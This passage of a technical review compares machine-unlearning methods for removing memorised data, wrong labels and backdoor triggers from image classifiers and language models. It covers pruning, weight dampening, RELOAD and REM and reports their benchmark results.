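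Selecting whole channels also worked better than selecting single weights. When the team applied DEL's criterion to individual weights in the two-class setting, accuracy fell 15.1 points below the retrained network's on the forget set and 11.6 points below on test images. They suggest that estimates for single weights are error-prone and that grouping weights smooths out the errors. This is a practical problem for removing information one redundant weight at a time.

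They also tested Maini and colleagues' search for the fewest neurons that must be changed to flip a prediction. They reset every channel the search found for any image in the forget set, but accuracy on that set remained 13.3 points above the retrained network's. Changing a few neurons doesn't make the network behave as if it had never seen an image, even though it may be enough to flip the prediction.

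### A small gradient can mean two things

In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use almost the opposite rule to DEL, which treats a small gradient as a sign that a weight doesn't matter. Their method, RELOAD, resets weights whose gradient on the forget set is small relative to their gradient on all the data. They reason that training has already adjusted these weights to suit the forget set, so little is left to correct.

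RELOAD doesn't need to keep the forgotten data. A company stores the total gradient $\nabla L(D)$ from the end of training, and later subtracts the gradient on the data it still has:

$$\nabla L(D_{\text{forget}})=\nabla L(D)-\nabla L(D_{\text{retain}}).$$

RELOAD chooses which weights to reset by dividing the forget set's contribution to each weight's gradient by the total gradient. If a weight has a total gradient of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.4 on the retained data, the forget set accounts for the remaining 0.1, so the ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. RELOAD moves all the weights one step in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set, resets the weights with the lowest ratios and fine-tunes the network.

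When RELOAD was used to remove a random 10% of CIFAR-100's training images, the network's accuracy on those images differed from a retrained network's by 0.30 points, compared with 13.14 for SalUn. SalUn did much better in the experiments by Torkzadehmahani and colleagues, so such comparisons depend heavily on the dataset and tuning. DEL and RELOAD both work well although they are based on opposite interpretations of small gradients, which is further reason to doubt that a method's success after fine-tuning shows where the network stored the forgotten examples.

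### Comparing the two kinds of importance

Neither rule looks only for specific weights, the ones that matter to the forget set and that the retained set can spare. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, tried to find them by dividing one importance by the other. For each weight $\theta_i$, they computed the diagonal Fisher information on the forget set, $F_{f,i}$, and on all the training data, $F_{D,i}$. If $F_{f,i}>\alpha F_{D,i}$, the weight shrinks:

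$$\theta_i\leftarrow\beta\theta_i,\qquad \beta=\min\!\left(\frac{\lambda F_{D,i}}{F_{f,i}},\,1\right).$$

Otherwise it stays the same. The method uses no fine-tuning. For one common classifier, they set $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$.

Suppose a weight of 0.6 has an importance of 40 for the forget set and 2 for all the data. The ratio is 20, which is above the threshold of 10, so the weight is multiplied by $\beta=2/40=0.05$ and shrinks to 0.03. If its importance for the forget set were 19, the ratio would be 9.5 and the weight would not change, but at 21 the ratio would be 10.5 and the weight would lose 90.5% of its value.

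Foster and colleagues introduced gradual shrinking because pruning, which sets weights to zero, treats a borderline weight the same as an extreme one. But with these settings, every selected weight loses at least 90% of its value, so the method is close to pruning.

The ratio also ignores how much a weight matters overall. A weight with importances of 4,000 and 200 has the same ratio as one with importances of 40 and 2, although shrinking the first could do far more damage. A weight with importances of 0.04 and 0.002 has that ratio too, even though it hardly affects either set.

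The size of the forget set imposes another limit. If it makes up a fraction $f$ of the data, it contributes $fF_{f,i}$ to the average $F_{D,i}$, so the ratio cannot exceed $1/f$. If the forget set is a tenth of the data, no weight can have a ratio above 10, and the usual threshold selects no weights. A lower threshold selects more weights that matter for other data. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues tested the method on a random tenth of CIFAR-10, and the resulting network's test accuracy was 11.6 points below that of a retrained network.

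The method did better at removing a whole class. To remove rockets from a CIFAR-100 classifier, Foster and colleagues changed 1.7% of the weights. Accuracy fell from 80.90% to zero on rockets, but only from 76.27% to 74.54% on the other classes. This took two minutes, compared with 30 for retraining. However, the weights for a whole class can hold a pattern common to many images rather than details of individual images.

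Their test on 100 random CIFAR-10 images is closer to a test of memorisation, but there was little memorised information to remove. The original network classified 95.30% of the images correctly, and a network retrained without them classified 94.10% correctly, a difference of about one image. Selective Synaptic Dampening lowered accuracy to 93.61% on those images and from 90.71% to 88.68% on the retained ones, so in this case it mostly damaged the network's performance.

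### Do smaller or larger networks forget more easily?

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, propose pruning a network first and unlearning afterwards. For unlearning by gradient ascent, they derive an upper limit on the distance between the resulting weights and those of a retrained network:

$$e(m)=O\!\left(\eta^2 t\,\lVert m\odot(\theta_t-\theta_0)\rVert_2\,\sigma(m)\right).$$

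Here $\eta$ is the size of each training step, $t$ is the number of steps and $\theta_t-\theta_0$ is the change in the weights during training. The mask $m$ is 1 for a weight that remains and 0 for a pruned one, and $\sigma(m)$ is the highest curvature among the remaining weights. Pruning removes terms from the distance, so the limit falls. A lower limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and distance between weights is a poor measure of unlearning.

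In experiments on CIFAR-10, pruning the smallest 95% of a classifier's weights made fine-tuning more effective at removing a class. After fine-tuning on the other nine classes, the full network was still 77% accurate on the removed class, while the pruned network was only 26% accurate. The benefit was much smaller when removing a random 10% of images. Pruning reduced the average gap between fine-tuning and retraining, across four measures of forgetting and accuracy, from 2.74 to 1.92 points. It also lowered the retrained network's test accuracy from 94.42% to 93.33%.

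The choice of pruning method matters because the pattern of missing weights can depend on the data to be forgotten. Repeated rounds of pruning and training gave the best test accuracy, but unlearning got worse as more weights were pruned. Jia and colleagues attribute this decline to the method relying heavily on the training data, including the forget set. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) treats a sparse network as weights multiplied by a mask. If the forgotten data helped determine the mask, retraining the remaining weights would not remove all of that data's influence.

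Jia and colleagues also developed the shrinking penalty in the table of DEL's results. It adds $\gamma\sum_i|\theta_i|$ to the loss during fine-tuning, so a weight shrinks unless that would raise the loss on the retained data by more than it lowers the penalty. This gradually selects redundant weights without using the forget set.

Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They varied the number of channels in each layer and used three unlearning methods, tuned separately for each width, to remove 200 images. Unlearning worked best in overparameterised networks, which they define as wide enough to classify every training image correctly. Wide networks could change their predictions near a forgotten image without changing most other predictions.

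The two findings don't necessarily conflict. The classifier that Alon and Dar tested became overparameterised on CIFAR-10 at a fifth of its normal width. In most layers, the number of weights is proportional to the number of input channels times the number of output channels, so a network a fifth as wide has about 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the weights. The pruned network of Jia and colleagues kept 5% of its weights and, after retraining, classified 100% of the retained images correctly, so it was both sparse and overparameterised. Researchers could test whether sparsity helps beyond the effect of overparameterisation by pruning networks of several widths and retuning each unlearning method.

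Alon and Dar also found that the shrinking penalty fails when the goal is to make the network stop giving the labels of the forgotten images. They attribute this failure to the penalty not using the forget set. But a method that imitates retraining should fail that test on ordinary images, since a retrained network would still classify most of them correctly. The failure matters more when the forgotten images were mislabelled, because the network does need to stop giving those labels.

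### Sending wrong labels to new neurons

Some methods avoid the search for memorised content by creating a place for it. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, do this after training, for image classifiers that learned from corrupted data. They assume that the developer has found only some of the corrupted images. Retraining is then no longer a reliable standard, because the undiscovered images are still in the retained set. REM has four steps:

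1. Add new channels with random weights to each layer.
2. Using only the known corrupted images, train the original weights away from the wrong labels until the network rarely gives them.
3. Fine-tune the enlarged network on all the training data. Every image uses all the original channels plus a random selection of the new ones, but the known corrupted images all share the same selection. Keep training the original weights away from the known wrong labels.
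4. Delete the new channels.

In the third step, the shared selection gives the network an easy way to lower its loss on corrupted images without changing the original weights. Training on the correctly labelled images in the same step repairs the damage from the second step.

The team corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by giving them random wrong labels, swapping the labels of two classes, or adding a small visual trigger and giving every image with the trigger the same label. The table gives averages over all three methods and over ten discovery rates, from 10% to 100% of the corrupted images.

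| Method | True label given for corrupted images | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the known corrupted images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Example-tied dropout | 57.0% | 88.0% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| REM's second step alone | 64.8% | 87.6% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Example-tied dropout worked well on random wrong labels but failed on triggers. Because hundreds of images share a trigger, the network learns it as a general pattern and stores it in the neurons that are always on.

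Potion, a successor to Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed triggers well but ruined the network when used to remove random wrong labels. Schoepf and colleagues explain that a trigger may depend on a few neurons, while there is no reason to expect unrelated errors to share a location. If they are right, changing a small set of weights is a poor way to correct scattered mistakes, even when each mistake depends on only a few neurons.

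Redirection accounts for only part of REM's success. The team multiplied the two accuracies in the table into a single score, which was 73.4 for REM and 56.4 for its second step alone. When they replaced redirection with fine-tuning on the retained set but kept training the original weights away from the known wrong labels, the score was 69.8, so most of the improvement didn't require the new channels. These scores measure outputs, so they don't show whether traces of the wrong labels remain in the original weights.

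### Setting neurons aside during training

Ghosal and colleagues' Memorization Sinks applies the idea behind example-tied dropout to language models. Each text's ID number determines which of the reserved neurons are on while the model trains on it, so a repeated text always uses the same ones. After training, developers switch off all the reserved neurons.

In small models trained on simple children's stories, switching them off left the loss on the repeated texts high, whereas an ordinary model's loss on those texts was almost zero. This held across several model sizes.

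The method depends on what share of the reserved neurons each text uses. If each text uses 10% of them, each neuron stores details for about a tenth of the texts. At 60%, training on most other texts also changes the neurons that hold a given text. Performance broke down when the share was too high, and Ghosal and colleagues suspect this is because later training overwrites what the neurons have stored. If the details don't last in the reserved neurons, the shared neurons may learn them instead.

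Developers also have to recognise repeated texts, because the method isolated memorised text less well when half the identifying numbers were wrong. Web pages often repeat a passage with a different heading or a few changed words, so a system that treats every version as a new text could have the same problem.

In both methods, developers decide where the unwanted content should go, so they don't have to search a finished network for it. But removing all the reserved neurons also removes useful details. Removing only the neurons for one text would damage the network's memory of other texts, because texts share neurons.

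### Four practical cases

For wrong labels, REM has the best results when developers know only some of the errors. It changes all the original weights, so developers don't need to decide which are redundant. If they know none of the errors, they could use the K-FAC edit, which raised a vision transformer's accuracy on new images without a list of errors. Developers should mainly check whether the network gives the true label for corrupted images that were not identified to the method. They should also test it on rare images with correct labels, because removing the errors can easily remove what the network learned about these images too. The most likely failure is that fine-tuning on undiscovered errors brings the problem back. This is especially likely with a trigger, because a few remaining examples can teach the network the whole pattern.

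Removing one person's records requires a different target, because a network trained without them would still get many of them right. DEL is a reasonable choice if the records are still available, while RELOAD allows a company to delete the records immediately. Both methods change a chosen set of weights and then fine-tune the network. DEL's main tests removed thousands of images at once, so its results may not apply to one person with twenty images.

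An average can hide failures on the few records that the network memorised, so it is better to compare the network's output for each record with the outputs of several retrained networks, and then run a confidence-based membership inference attack. A method can also remove too much. If a network misclassifies photographs that a retrained one would get right, the errors may reveal whose data the company removed. Repeated removal requests add to the damage, and Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their method can handle only a limited number without a repair step.

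Developers can best prevent verbatim memorisation by acting before training, either by removing duplicates or by using Memorization Sinks. If they have a finished model and a list of the memorised passages, they can look for weights that matter to those passages but not to a broad sample of other text, as BalancedSubnet does. If they have no list, they can remove low-curvature directions. This suppresses more of the passages they didn't know to look for, but it damages arithmetic and recall of rare facts, so they need to test both.

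They should also measure the probability the model assigns to each passage instead of counting exact reproductions, and briefly retrain the model on half the passages to see whether it starts reproducing the other half again. With BalancedSubnet, the most likely failure is that the model stops reproducing the listed passages but still reproduces other memorised ones.

A body of facts, such as everything a model has stored about a group of people, is the hardest kind of information to remove by changing only a small set of weights. The weights that store facts can also support other abilities, and a model can stop outputting facts that it still stores. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues cite work by Guo and colleagues in which using common methods to locate facts and changing only those weights worked no better than changing the whole model, and sometimes worse. A method based on a more detailed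 analysis of how the model retrieves facts did better, so locating them may still be useful.

Newatia and colleagues used RELOAD to remove information about invented authors from Llama-2-7B, changing less than 7% of its weights in under eight minutes. The model was scored on how closely it resembled one never trained on those authors. Its score rose from 0.003 to 0.40, while another method reached 0.99.

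If the facts must not come back, it is safer to change every weight, either by distilling the unlearned model into a fresh network or by using UNDO. Developers should then run a relearning test, comparing the new model with one that never learned the facts, and a second test that rounds the new model's weights to four bits. If the facts return in either test, the remaining option is to retrain the model on filtered data.
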